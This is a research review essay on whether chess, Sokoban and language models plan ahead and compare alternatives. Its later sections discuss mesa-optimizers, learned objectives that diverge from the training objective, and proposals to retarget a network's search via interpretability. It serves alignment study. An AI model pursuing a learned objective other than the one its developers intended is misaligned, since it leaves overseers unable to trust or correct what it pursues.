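Jacopin therefore ran another test that needed no features, copying all the activations at the newline from one poem into another that differed only in the last word of the third line. Gemma then switched to the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines.

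This result rules out the newline as the main place where Gemma stores its rhyme, at least for these poems. The model could still represent the rhyme in advance somewhere else, because it could look back at the last word of the third line, which was still in the prompt. In Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen-3, larger models look back at the earlier rhyme word in this way. Gemma also rhymed on only 20% to 42% of these prompts, so it may have had few plans for the intervention to disrupt.

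The results suggest that planning a rhyme depends on model size, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably far larger than the models Jacopin tested. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also supports this. Its probes of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models predicted the coming rhyme better from the newline than from the first word of the next line, and this advantage grew with model size. But the newline comes right after the word that sets the rhyme, so a probe could succeed there even if the model has not chosen a word. Claude also differs from the open models in its training, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment on it. A size threshold is a reasonable guess, but it still needs testing on larger open models.

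### What two candidate words show

Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Both words were therefore possible endings that could shape the line. This is more direct evidence that a model represents alternatives than most of the chess experiments provide, because those follow a single sequence of moves.

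However, having two candidates does not show that the model compared where they would lead. Every language model assigns probabilities to many possible next words, and it can do this from learned associations without working out the sentence that would follow each one. The model may have favoured "rabbit" simply because the word rhymes and is associated with carrots. To evaluate the two words explicitly, the model would have to give each a score that depended on the line it could write towards that word. Lindsey and colleagues trace connections from the rhyme to the candidates and from the candidates to the line, but they describe none that carry an evaluation of a possible line back to the candidates.

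The injected words are also a reason for caution, because the model wrote a line that led up to "green" even though it does not rhyme with "light". A model that checked each candidate against the rhyme should have rejected "green", though the injection may have been strong enough to override such a check. A better test would use two candidates that fit the rhyme and subject equally well, and vary only how easily a sensible line could lead to each. If the activations at the newline favoured the easier candidate before the model had written any of the line, that would be evidence that the model had compared the two.

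## Do decoded plans show that alternatives were evaluated?

Claude's activations contained two candidate rhymes at once, but the experiment did not show that the model had compared the lines leading to them. The chess and Sokoban results leave a similar gap. A network explicitly evaluates alternatives if it meets three conditions:

1. It represents at least two rival lines, each of which continues beyond the first action.
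2. It gives each line a score that depends on the line's predicted consequences.
3. Changing one line's score, and nothing else, can change which line it follows.

Let c_i be the network's internal prediction of where line i leads. The network computes a score v_i = f(c_i) for each line and plays the first action of the highest-scoring line.

To test the second condition, an experimenter has to leave the board alone, change the prediction c_i in the network's activations, and check whether v_i changes with it. Altering the board is not enough, because any strong player becomes less likely to choose a move if someone alters the board so that the move fails, whether that player calculates or just recognises the position.

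| Case | Rival lines represented | Score from predicted consequences | Changing a score changes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, one winning line | Not tested | Not shown | Not tested |
| Leela, two good first moves | Yes, indirectly (patching) | Not shown | Partly: damaging one line's later square often favours the other line |
| Cambridge Sokoban agent | One after another (probes) | Indirectly: unworkable routes disappear | Not tested: the edits changed routes, not scores |
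| FAR.AI Sokoban agent | Yes (channels read directly) | Partly: obstacles count, length does not | Partly (ablation and edited activations) |
| Claude, couplets | Two final words (features) | Not shown | Not tested: suppressing one word led to the other |

No case clearly meets all three conditions, and the FAR.AI agent comes closest. Leela's value head outputs a score for the current position as a whole, so researchers had to play each rival move on the board to get a rating for it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* describes attention between two mating lines as "suggesting a sophisticated evaluation of multiple winning lines". This goes further than the evidence allows, because attention weights show that information passes between squares but not that the information is a rating.

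The Cambridge agent often extends several routes during the same tick, but most of these routes are for different boxes. Routes for different boxes are parts of one plan, so they count as alternatives only if they conflict.

### What labels from played moves leave out

The Sokoban probes learned from labels that record what the agent later did. A square on a route the agent considered and rejected therefore gets the same label, "never", as a square it did not consider.

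Training a probe on these labels makes it ignore rejected routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "down" channel has an activation of 0.9 along the route the agent takes, 0.5 along a route it rejects, and 0 elsewhere. A probe that outputs "down" above 0.7 matches every label and shows only the chosen route. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would show both routes, but training would count each "down" along the rejected route as an error. If the agent kept rejected routes in separate channels, the probe would either ignore those channels or use them as evidence for "never".

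Probes sometimes pick up routes that the agent later drops, and these count against the probe's accuracy. Bush and colleagues report that almost all the mistakes in their decoded plans disappear at later steps. Some appear at only one layer, in a plan that is otherwise correct, and they suggest that the agent may be considering variations. These mistakes could be traces of alternative routes the agent considered, but some may be errors by the probe. To tell them apart, one could check whether the wrongly decoded moves form workable routes more often than expected by chance.

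In chess, the probe's labels don't have to come from the move Leela plays. Jenner's bilinear probe takes the first move's target square as an input, so an experimenter can also apply it to a move that Leela doesn't play. On the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues could often decode the continuation of a move that Leela did not play. But they did not also decode a continuation for the move it did play, so the result does not show that Leela represented both lines at once.

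A more direct approach would be to collect labels for every available first action. The experimenter would force the agent to take each action in turn, let it finish the level each time, and record what it did and how much reward it earned. A probe would then predict the continuation or the reward from the name of the action and the activations from before it was forced. The probe would need to outperform the same probe trained on the raw board and on an untrained network's activations. Failure could mean that the agent works out a continuation only after being forced to take that action.

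Another approach is to compare pairs of boards that differ only near the end of a line the agent rejects, and on which the agent behaves identically. The labels from played moves are the same for both boards, so a probe can't learn to distinguish the boards from those labels. If, over many such pairs, the activations at the start of the rejected line indicate whether the end of the line works, the network has followed that line beyond its first step. Editing those activations would then show whether they affect the agent's choice.

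The clearest signs of alternative plans so far come from methods that don't rely on labels taken from the plan the network chose. Taufeeque and colleagues looked directly at the network's channels and saw two routes for the same box. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude were also found without such labels.

### Three mechanisms behind the same decoded plan

A decoded plan could come from at least three mechanisms. The network might recognise a multi-move pattern, an arrangement of pieces or walls that usually makes a certain first action good. A probe can then decode a later move because its square belongs to the pattern. The network might instead build a single line step by step and repair it wherever it fails. Jenner has described a chess version in which Leela evaluates one promising line and, if it turns out badly, falls back on a move that merely looks safe. Or the network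 might build several lines, score them and choose the best.

To separate these mechanisms, imagine a position with two workable lines, A and B, in which the network slightly prefers A. An experimenter adds an obstacle near the far end of one line and leaves the other alone. The mechanisms predict different results:

| Mechanism | Obstacle on A, the preferred line | Obstacle on B, the other line |
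|---|---|---|
| Recognised pattern | The network drops A if its training covered obstacles like this one, and otherwise still follows A | It still follows A |
| One line, repaired | It drops A once it has traced the line as far as the obstacle, and builds a replacement only then | Nothing changes, because it has not built B |
| Several lines compared | A's score falls and it switches to B, which it had already built | It still follows A, but B's score falls and A's lead grows |

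Placing an obstacle on A does little to distinguish repair from comparison, because the agent abandons A under either mechanism. The five walls that Bush and colleagues added during play all blocked the route the agent had planned, so its new routes are consistent with both. An obstacle on B is more informative, but the agent's behaviour stays the same, so the experimenter has to look for the difference in its activations.

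Another test is to make A worse than B without blocking it. If the network only repairs broken plans, it should keep A, which still works. If it compares plans, it should switch as soon as A becomes the worse one. Bush and colleagues set up this test by removing a wall to open a shorter route. The plan switched in three examples, two where the wall disappeared after the first step and one where it disappeared after the second. The plan stayed the same in two examples, where the wall disappeared after the second and third steps. This hints that the agent compares routes only until it has settled on one, but five hand-built levels are too few to establish a pattern.

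In an agent that computes in ticks, timing helps to distinguish recognition from repair and comparison. The Cambridge agent needs more thinking steps in longer corridors, which is evidence against it simply recognising a single pattern. However, repair and comparison can both involve tracing a route step by step, so the corridor levels don't distinguish between them.

The chess experiments already include distant obstacles, such as the piece on h6 that spoils the rook mate. Leela responds to that piece, but a network that relies on patterns could do the same if it had learned this exception in training. In the experiment with two good first moves, each of Cruz's altered boards spoiled both lines, so the experiment did not compare complete boards with only one line spoiled.

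### Pattern recognition and algorithm

Jenner argued online with p.b., who wrote the critique based on composed problems, about whether the first of these mechanisms is distinct from look-ahead. p.b. described how a network could learn the knight sacrifice on g6 as a pattern. It would first learn that the move is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file, and it would sometimes play the sacrifice when it doesn't work. More training would then add exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

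Such a network also relies on information about h4, so damaging the activations there would impair its play as it does Leela's. p.b. therefore argued that the methods used on Leela could not separate the two explanations even in principle. Both require the information to be there and differ only in how the network produces it.

Jenner replied that the difference is one of degree. A network could learn the pattern for exactly these squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could learn more generally that the pawn on h7 cannot safely recapture, and so find other captures on g6. Jenner thought that this range continues from very simple patterns to very general algorithms, and that Leela was probably somewhere in the middle. As evidence that it had moved beyond narrow patterns, he pointed to attention heads that do the same job in a wide range of positions.

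For p.b., all these steps only broaden pattern recognition. A network may have a general circuit for working out where bishops can go. But if its training never included a piece blocking this kind of mate, that circuit would not lead it to reject the sacrifice. A network that looks ahead would represent the position after the rook check, apply the same circuit there, and find the block. It could combine familiar parts in a way it had not seen in training.

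Jenner asked how far a lesson about one such block would generalize. It might apply only to a rook on h4, or to the whole h-file, any mate by a rook, mates by a bishop, or even a rook trapping a queen. The far end of his range was a player whose success depends only on how deep and branching the problem is, not on whether it looks familiar. He considered this an ideal that people don't reach either.

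p.b. also proposed an experiment. One would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but leave one tactical theme out of the mate examples while keeping it in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could follow its own predicted moves to the final position and see the mate. A network that relies on patterns would have no example connecting this theme with mate, and p.b. expected Leela's kind of network to fail. Jenner expected it to succeed if the theme was very narrow, and was unsure about a broad one such as all back-rank mates. He added that success would be more likely if the two predictions shared most of the network's computation.

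p.b. and Jenner also disagreed about whether a spectrum would imply a turning point. p.b. expected one in training, after which a general procedure replaces much of the stored knowledge, as happens in some small networks trained on toy tasks. Jenner saw none on his spectrum, which runs from a look-up table to a brute-force tree search without heuristics, because a network can store less as soon as it moves away from the table. Even so, he would probably have agreed with p.b. about which side of such a point Leela was on.

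p.b. is right that decoding and patching in familiar kinds of position leave recognition open as an explanation. Jenner's point is also sound, because a pattern that covers enough unfamiliar cases becomes hard to tell from an algorithm. They could make progress without agreeing on the words by leaving a particular combination of familiar parts out of training and measuring how often the network still handles it.

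However, that experiment would not settle whether the network evaluates alternatives. Even a very general algorithm might follow only one line, and a collection of patterns might score many first moves without working out any of their consequences. Showing that Leela has a general procedure would strengthen the case for look-ahead, but showing that it searches would still require evidence of alternative lines and their scores.

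### Competing routes in Sokoban

Whether the Sokoban agents evaluate their plans depends partly on how strictly one defines "evaluate". In their appendix, Bush and colleagues require only that an agent "somehow" predict and evaluate the consequences of its actions. Elsewhere in the appendix they are stricter and require the agent to arrive at its plan by evaluating different possible plans.

An agent that repairs a single plan meets the stricter version only if the abandoned plan and its replacement count as different plans evaluated in turn. Bush and colleagues infer evaluation mainly from the fact that bad routes disappear. But in the FAR.AI agent, negative activations from a wall can erase a route without any separate judgement. A route's disappearance alone therefore doesn't show that the agent scored it and compared it with another, although the erasure itself could be called an evaluation.

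#### The case that the competition compares values

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels resemble a Q function, which estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. Positive activations spread along a route from targets, and negative ones spread from obstacles, so the activation for "down" on a box's square comes to reflect what lies further along that route. The network usually picks the direction with the higher activation.

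They also list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a rule for choosing which states to explore next, and a value function for picking the final plan. They believe parts of the agent correspond to all four. In A*, the exploration rule adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, while the final choice uses the actual length of a finished path. The Sokoban agent instead uses the same activations to represent routes, extend them and choose between them.

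The dead-end level is the best evidence for this view. When the researchers reversed the negative activations at a distant wall, they changed the agent's internal prediction without changing the board, and the agent kept a route it would otherwise have dropped. At least in this level, the support for a route depends on a predicted consequence and affects the agent's choice.

This may also explain why the same group failed in 2024 to find a separate value for each plan. If a route's strength is its score, a search for values stored elsewhere would miss it.

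#### The case that it is a race

A true Q function should give a lower value to a longer route, because the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. A route with 13 pushes should score at least 0.6 points less than one with seven, not counting any difference in walking. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations do not reflect this penalty. The agent usually chooses short routes because the kernels extend every route at a limited speed, so a short one tends to connect its box and target sooner. A completed route then becomes stronger and suppresses the others.

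Researchers tested an agent on a level where a box could reach its target by a route of length 13 or one of length 7. Before the agent began, they wrote most of each route into its memory. When each route was missing two squares, both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation and won. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the shorter one won.

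Both runs used the same board and the same routes, and each route would have earned the same reward in either run. The runs differed only in how much of each route the agent still had to build, yet the agent chose a different route. An agent that compared predicted rewards should have picked the shorter route both times. This is strong evidence against the agent scoring routes by their full consequences, though it comes from a single level and from memory states that the agent would be unlikely to reach on its own.

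A race between routes is arguably a kind of search, because it can compare their lengths. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, explores all paths at the same rate and stops when one reaches the goal, so it finds the shortest path without calculating the total length of every alternative. Similarly, when the Sokoban agent starts both routes from nothing, the time each takes to connect is a rough measure of its length. But this doesn't justify calling the process explicit evaluation, because a head start can change which route connects first while the predicted consequences stay the same.

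The two favourable experiments also support different halves of the standard, but neither shows the agent building two complete routes and choosing between them because their consequences differ. In the level with two equally good routes, the agent builds both and one suppresses the other, but their consequences are the same. In the dead-end level, a bad consequence does change the agent's choice, but the replacement route grows only after the first has weakened, which looks more like repair than a comparison of alternatives.

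A suitable level would give a box two workable routes, the quicker of which would strand another box. If both routes formed completely and the agent then chose the slower one, the race alone could not explain the choice. The researchers could then reverse the activations that represent the conflict with the other box. If the agent switched to the quicker route, that would be much better evidence that it had compared the routes by their consequences.

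## Why look-ahead does not show that the objective can be swapped

Suppose a Sokoban agent rejected a quicker route because it predicted that the route would strand another box. The agent would be evaluating alternatives by their consequences, but we still wouldn't know whether anything inside it represents the aim of getting boxes onto targets, or whether someone could replace that aim without changing the planning. This matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to make that kind of replacement when a system has learned the wrong objective.

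### Optimizers and their objectives

The usual vocabulary for this subject comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. Its objective, called the base objective, is the reward or loss that the programmers chose. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer. The criterion it uses in its search is its mesa-objective, which may differ from the base objective.

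Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in these mazes, so training cannot favour one goal over the other. If the doors in a new maze are blue and some other objects are red, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

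Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser concerns a system's internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system meets it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching for a good way to do that. One can still describe any system's behaviour, including a bottle cap's, as maximising some objective, which they call the behavioral objective. A Sokoban agent's behavioral objective is roughly to fill the targets in few steps. It doesn't follow that the agent represents that objective internally and checks plans against it.

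Look-ahead can fail to meet the definition even when a network uses it well. Training may have strengthened connections from a promising rook move to the sacrifice that prepares it because those connections led to good moves, without making the network represent winning anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

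### Retargeting a search

If a network does search and its objective is in one place, researchers could try to overwrite the objective. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that an AI system develops an internal concept for something we would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends, and that it also develops a general-purpose search that can be pointed at different objectives. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find both, then point the search at the concept.

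The second assumption can be written more exactly. Let P be the network's planning procedure, s the situation it faces and q its representation of the objective, so that

plan = P(s, q)

The search is retargetable if we can replace q with q′, leave P unchanged, and get a plan P(s, q′) that is good for the new objective. Retargetability is a matter of degree, since P might work for many objectives or only for a few that are similar to the original.

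Wentworth takes the assumption that the objective can be swapped from the argument for mesa-optimizers, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not require it. A network could score plans against an explicit objective and still use a planning procedure that works only for that objective.

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one reader raised this problem using the search algorithm A*, which relies on an estimate of the distance remaining. The reader argued that changing the goal isn't enough, because the estimate was designed for the old goal and would misdirect the search. Wentworth replied that a system can generate estimates for new goals by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a usable estimate for any start and destination.

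Another reader imagined retargeting the chess engine Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it has at any point in a game. The basic search would carry over, but Stockfish is fast because it has specialised ways of telling who is winning, and these would not help with the new task. The reader expected training to favour such shortcuts in most systems because they save so much computation. One reply agreed but argued that a system that specialised would not be a general AI, and that general systems pose most of the risk. On this view, even a supporter of Wentworth's proposal has little reason to expect retargetable search in networks that learned a single game, such as Leela and the Sokoban agents.

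Wentworth also concedes that the proposal leaves open which objective to choose and doesn't seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence. The proposal is attractive because, if it worked, nobody would need to worry about a mismatch between the training reward and the objective the system had learned.

### Two planners with the same decoded plan

Imagine two Sokoban planners, A and B, which both find routes by growing arrows backwards from the squares where boxes should end up. Planner A stores two numbers, q_target and q_corner, that determine which squares those are. For each square x it computes

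G(x) = q_target · target(x) + q_corner · corner(x)

where target(x) is 1 on target squares and 0 elsewhere, and corner(x) is 1 in corners and 0 elsewhere. It then grows routes from every square where G(x) is 1. After training on ordinary Sokoban, q_target is 1 and q_corner is 0.

Planner B has neither the two numbers nor the map G. Its kernels respond to target squares in the image and place the first arrows beside them. Growing paths from target squares is part of how it plans, and nothing in its activations represents the choice of targets over other squares.

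Suppose a walled board has four columns, a to d from left to right, and four rows, 1 to 4 from bottom to top. The agent is on a2, a box is on b2, and the target is c2. Both planners form the same plan, a single arrow to the right on b2. A probe would decode this arrow equally well from either planner, and erasing it would disrupt both, so experiments on decoded plans could not distinguish the two planners.

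The difference appears when the goal is to push the boxes into corners instead. In planner A, the experimenter sets q_target to 0 and q_corner to 1. The nearest corner to the box is a1, so the same kernels now build a route down from b2 and left from b1. On the next board, the planner finds the corners without the experimenter's help.

Planner B has no such numbers to change. The experimenter could retrain it, or could add activations in the corners that imitate those of a target. The added activations would also send the box to a1. But the experimenter would have to find and mark the corners on every new board, because planner B would still send boxes to whatever looks like a target.

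Even planner A might fail. In ordinary Sokoban a box in a corner can never move again, so a good player learns to avoid corners that aren't targets. If planner A has learned to erase any route into such a corner, it will erase every route to its new goal. Like Stockfish's specialised knowledge, this rule helps with the original objective but gets in the way of the new one. A replaceable representation of the objective is therefore necessary but not sufficient for retargetable search.

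The real agent that Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered looks more like planner B. Its encoder starts routes directly beside the target squares. It also has channels that mostly mark targets, and some of these channels help stop a route when it arrives. The channels resemble the map G, not the two numbers that make targets the goal, so writing a false target into them might mislead the agent about where the targets are. Overwriting them might not even move the goal, because the encoder would still start routes at the real targets.

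### Changing the route, the goal's location or the meaning of success

The example separates three things an experimenter might change when steering an agent. They are easy to confuse because changing any one of them can make a box end up somewhere new.

| What changes | Example in Sokoban | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The route | A box reaches its target by the longer of two paths | The targets, and the aim of filling them |
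| Where the goal appears to be | Added activations imitate a target on an empty square | The aim of filling whatever looks like a target |
| What counts as success | The agent fills corners on every board and ignores targets | The procedure that finds and extends routes |

Both groups' edits changed the Sokoban agents' routes. When the Cambridge agent took a longer route, it still solved the level. Steering Leela against safe play changed its moves, but it solved more puzzles as a result, so it was still playing to win. These experiments are good evidence that plans influence behaviour, but they did not change the objective.

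### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) experimented on a different kind of agent and changed where the goal appeared to be. The agent was a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner, much like the agent in the red doors example.

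The network's choice between the cheese and the corner is partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese branches off from the route to the corner, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although only the steps should matter to a perfect navigator. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings influence which one it pursues.

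About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. The researchers found 11 with high activations at the location of the cheese. To test them, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The network's preferred action at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

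The comparison shows that the channels affect behaviour largely through the location of the cheese, and the 11% shows that they also carry other information that affects behaviour. The 40% is not a success rate, because the same turn at the fork may still lead to the cheese in its new place.

The researchers then edited a single activation, one of 32,768 at that point in the network. They chose a square in one of the 11 channels and set its activation to 5.5. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though in other cases it ignored the edit. To measure how reliably this works, they used the probabilities π(a_i | s_i) that the network gives to each action on the shortest path from the start to the chosen square. If the path has t steps, their measure is

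(π(a_0 | s_0) · π(a_1 | s_1) · … · π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}))^(1/t)

which is a kind of average probability per step. With no cheese in the maze, editing the one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all squares in mazes of 13 by 13. Smaller edits to all 11 channels at once raised this to 0.695.

If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would complete a ten-step path without a hesitation or wrong turn only 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. It could still arrive after a detour, which the measure doesn't count. The edits raised the average probability at every distance from the network's usual path to the top right, but worked less well for squares far from it. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

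Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations "retargetable", and one can indeed redirect the network without retraining it. But the edit changes where the cheese appears to be. In another experiment, they computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted it while the network was running. In many mazes, this had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the network seek cheese more strongly, although one might expect it to if the difference represented how much the network values cheese.

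A second difference, computed from a maze with an extra path into the far top-right corner, did draw the network towards that corner. It might have changed the balance between the network's two existing goals, which is closer to changing what counts as success, or it might have made the corner look easier to reach. Either way, the network already went for the corner, so the experiment did not give it a new objective.

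The study doesn't test whether the maze network looks ahead. The network may choose each step by a learned sense of direction, without representing the rest of the path. Researchers can therefore redirect this network but have no evidence that it plans. They have found plans in Sokoban agents but haven't demonstrated a way to replace those agents' objective. So evidence that a network plans doesn't show that its objective can be replaced, or vice versa.

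### An agent with goals in its weights

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes a more direct attempt at what Wentworth proposed. The author trained a transformer with about five million parameters to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and earn rewards for many achievements. An agent that pursues many goals with the same basic skills benefits more from keeping its current goal separate from its planning than a Sokoban agent, which only pushes boxes onto targets. The author considers it infeasible to retarget the Sokoban agent in its environment.

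In the first attempt, probes on the agent's activations accurately predicted its next achievement and the next item it would collect or make. Probes on the raw observation did just as well, because the agent's surroundings often make the next step obvious. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

The author then trained copies of the agent for 50 million more steps, each with a reward for just one thing, such as killing cows or making torches. The training discouraged large changes to the weights. The author transplanted the most-changed weights from each copy into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights were enough to make it perform as well on the new task as the retrained copy. When the author transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

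Retraining on a new reward does change what the agent pursues, by altering a small part of the network, but it doesn't show that the original agent had a replaceable objective. The agent also already had a use for the tasks it was retrained on. The author found no common set of weights that could be set to any goal, and suggests that the retraining mainly strengthened existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow. An objective can apparently be divided among many such reflexes, each with its own weights.

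### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban agent shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues had already argued that transformers are mesa-optimizers because they carry out a form of linear regression on the examples in their input. Taufeeque and colleagues don't consider this agentic, since it involves no series of actions towards a goal.

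Their case rests on the agent's planning process and on what they call its learned value function. This function is the activations in the path channels, which act somewhat like estimates of how good each direction is. Their case also depends on these values differing from the training reward. The activations leave out the penalty for each step, and the agent prefers short routes only because they tend to connect first.

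Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation with the experiment that made the agent choose a route of length 13 over one of length 7. They had predicted that the agent would prefer whichever route it could complete soonest. They conclude that in this level it really values a nearly complete plan.

To see what this means for swapping the objective, compare the agent with a planner that scores a finished route of n steps as

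v = 10 − 0.1n

Changing the minus sign to a plus would make this planner prefer long routes, with no other changes needed. The Sokoban agent has no such term to edit. To make it prefer long routes in general, an experimenter would have to change how the kernels extend routes, and the agent needs those same kernels to find any route at all. At least for this part of the objective, the same weights encode the preference and carry out the planning.

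The agent's estimate of its total future reward probably reflects the length of its plan. But its actions come from a separate output, and its choice of route doesn't follow that estimate.

#### The case for the claim

The agent builds routes that lead to a result several steps away, drops those that fail, and chooses between conflicting ones. Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not require an exhaustive search, accurate scores, or an objective that matches the reward. They introduced the term because they expected learned objectives to differ from the base objective while performing well in training. A preference for routes that connect quickly fits that description. In ordinary levels, it gives nearly the same results as a penalty for length, just as "reach something red" gives the same results as "reach a door" when all doors are red.

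The claim is also more specific than most in this area. Taufeeque and colleagues identify the weights that extend a route and those that suppress a competing one, and anyone can test their account because the network is public.

#### The case against it

The definition requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, and it is hard to say where this agent's objective is. The path activations could be called values, although they depend on how a route happened to grow as well as on where it leads.

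Taufeeque and colleagues read the missing step penalty as a sign that the agent has learned a slightly different objective from the one in training. It could equally mean that the activations do not express an objective, and that a preference for short routes emerges from the way they spread, without any comparison of paths. The experiment with the longer route cannot distinguish between these readings, because both predict that a head start will change which route the agent chooses.

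The agent is a good example of learned planning towards a goal, and we can reasonably call it a mesa-optimizer if we read "explicitly represented" loosely. If we read the phrase strictly, the evidence is not sufficient, so the claim to have answered the question is too strong. Even if we accepted the claim, it would not show that the agent's objective can be swapped, because the definition requires only that an objective be present, not that it be separable from the search.

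### Tests that could decide

The most direct test would be to carry out the corner experiment on the real Sokoban agent. The researchers could replace the filters they know respond to targets with filters that respond to corners, leave the extension kernels and the competition between routes unchanged, and test the agent on boards not used to design the edit. If the agent pushed boxes to the corners, its route-finding machinery would not depend on targets in particular, even if the objective is in the weights rather than in an activation. If it failed, the researchers would have to check whether it never built routes to the corners or built them and then erased them. Erased routes would suggest that the agent's rules for avoiding trapped boxes caused the failure.

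Another approach is to train agents under conditions that favor keeping the goal separate. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) describes a first step. An agent on a 4×4 grid can pick up one of three keys while avoiding a moving obstacle. The purple key earns a high reward for 15 rounds of training, then the blue key does for the next 15, and so on. At first the agent needs more than one 15-round period to learn either task. Later it recovers a high score on each task within a single period, usually reaching an average reward of 0.9 to 0.95 by the end. The pattern was consistent across ten random seeds.

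The author takes this quick relearning to suggest that the network has a separate representation of its goal, and proposes to edit it so that the agent collects yellow keys, which it was never specially rewarded for collecting. Success would be strong evidence that the objective can be replaced, because the agent could not have learned a separate set of reflexes for preferring yellow. A weaker test would transplant the goal from a version of the agent that collects blue keys into one that collects purple keys. The post reports only the training so far. The agent would also relearn quickly if it kept its general skill at reaching keys and relearned a simple preference for one colour each time, wherever in the network that preference is.

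p.b. proposed retraining Leela on help mates, which would give the network a new objective. The pieces would move as usual, but a good reply would be one that helps the opponent deliver mate, so much of what Leela has learned about defence would become useless or harmful. p.b. reasoned that Leela should adapt much better if it has learned an algorithm for looking ahead than if it relies on a large store of patterns from competitive chess, but also expected the result to be hard to interpret.

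Jenner replied that he expected Leela to learn help mates faster than a new network would, but he thought most of the advantage would come from something closer to pattern recognition than to search. Leela already represents which squares each piece attacks and what a mated king looks like, and both are useful in a help mate whether or not the network looks ahead. The two of them could therefore explain the same success differently.

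Success would also be weak evidence that the objective can be swapped, because further training can change any of Leela's weights and might rebuild the look-ahead for the new task instead of redirecting it. Experimenters could reduce this problem by freezing most of the network and training only a small part. Before training, they could also disable L12H12 and the other heads that carry information from later moves. If Leela still learned help mates just as quickly, its advantage over a new network would probably come from its knowledge of the pieces. If it learned much more slowly than with other heads of similar importance disabled, the intact network would be reusing its look-ahead for a purpose that its original training never rewarded.
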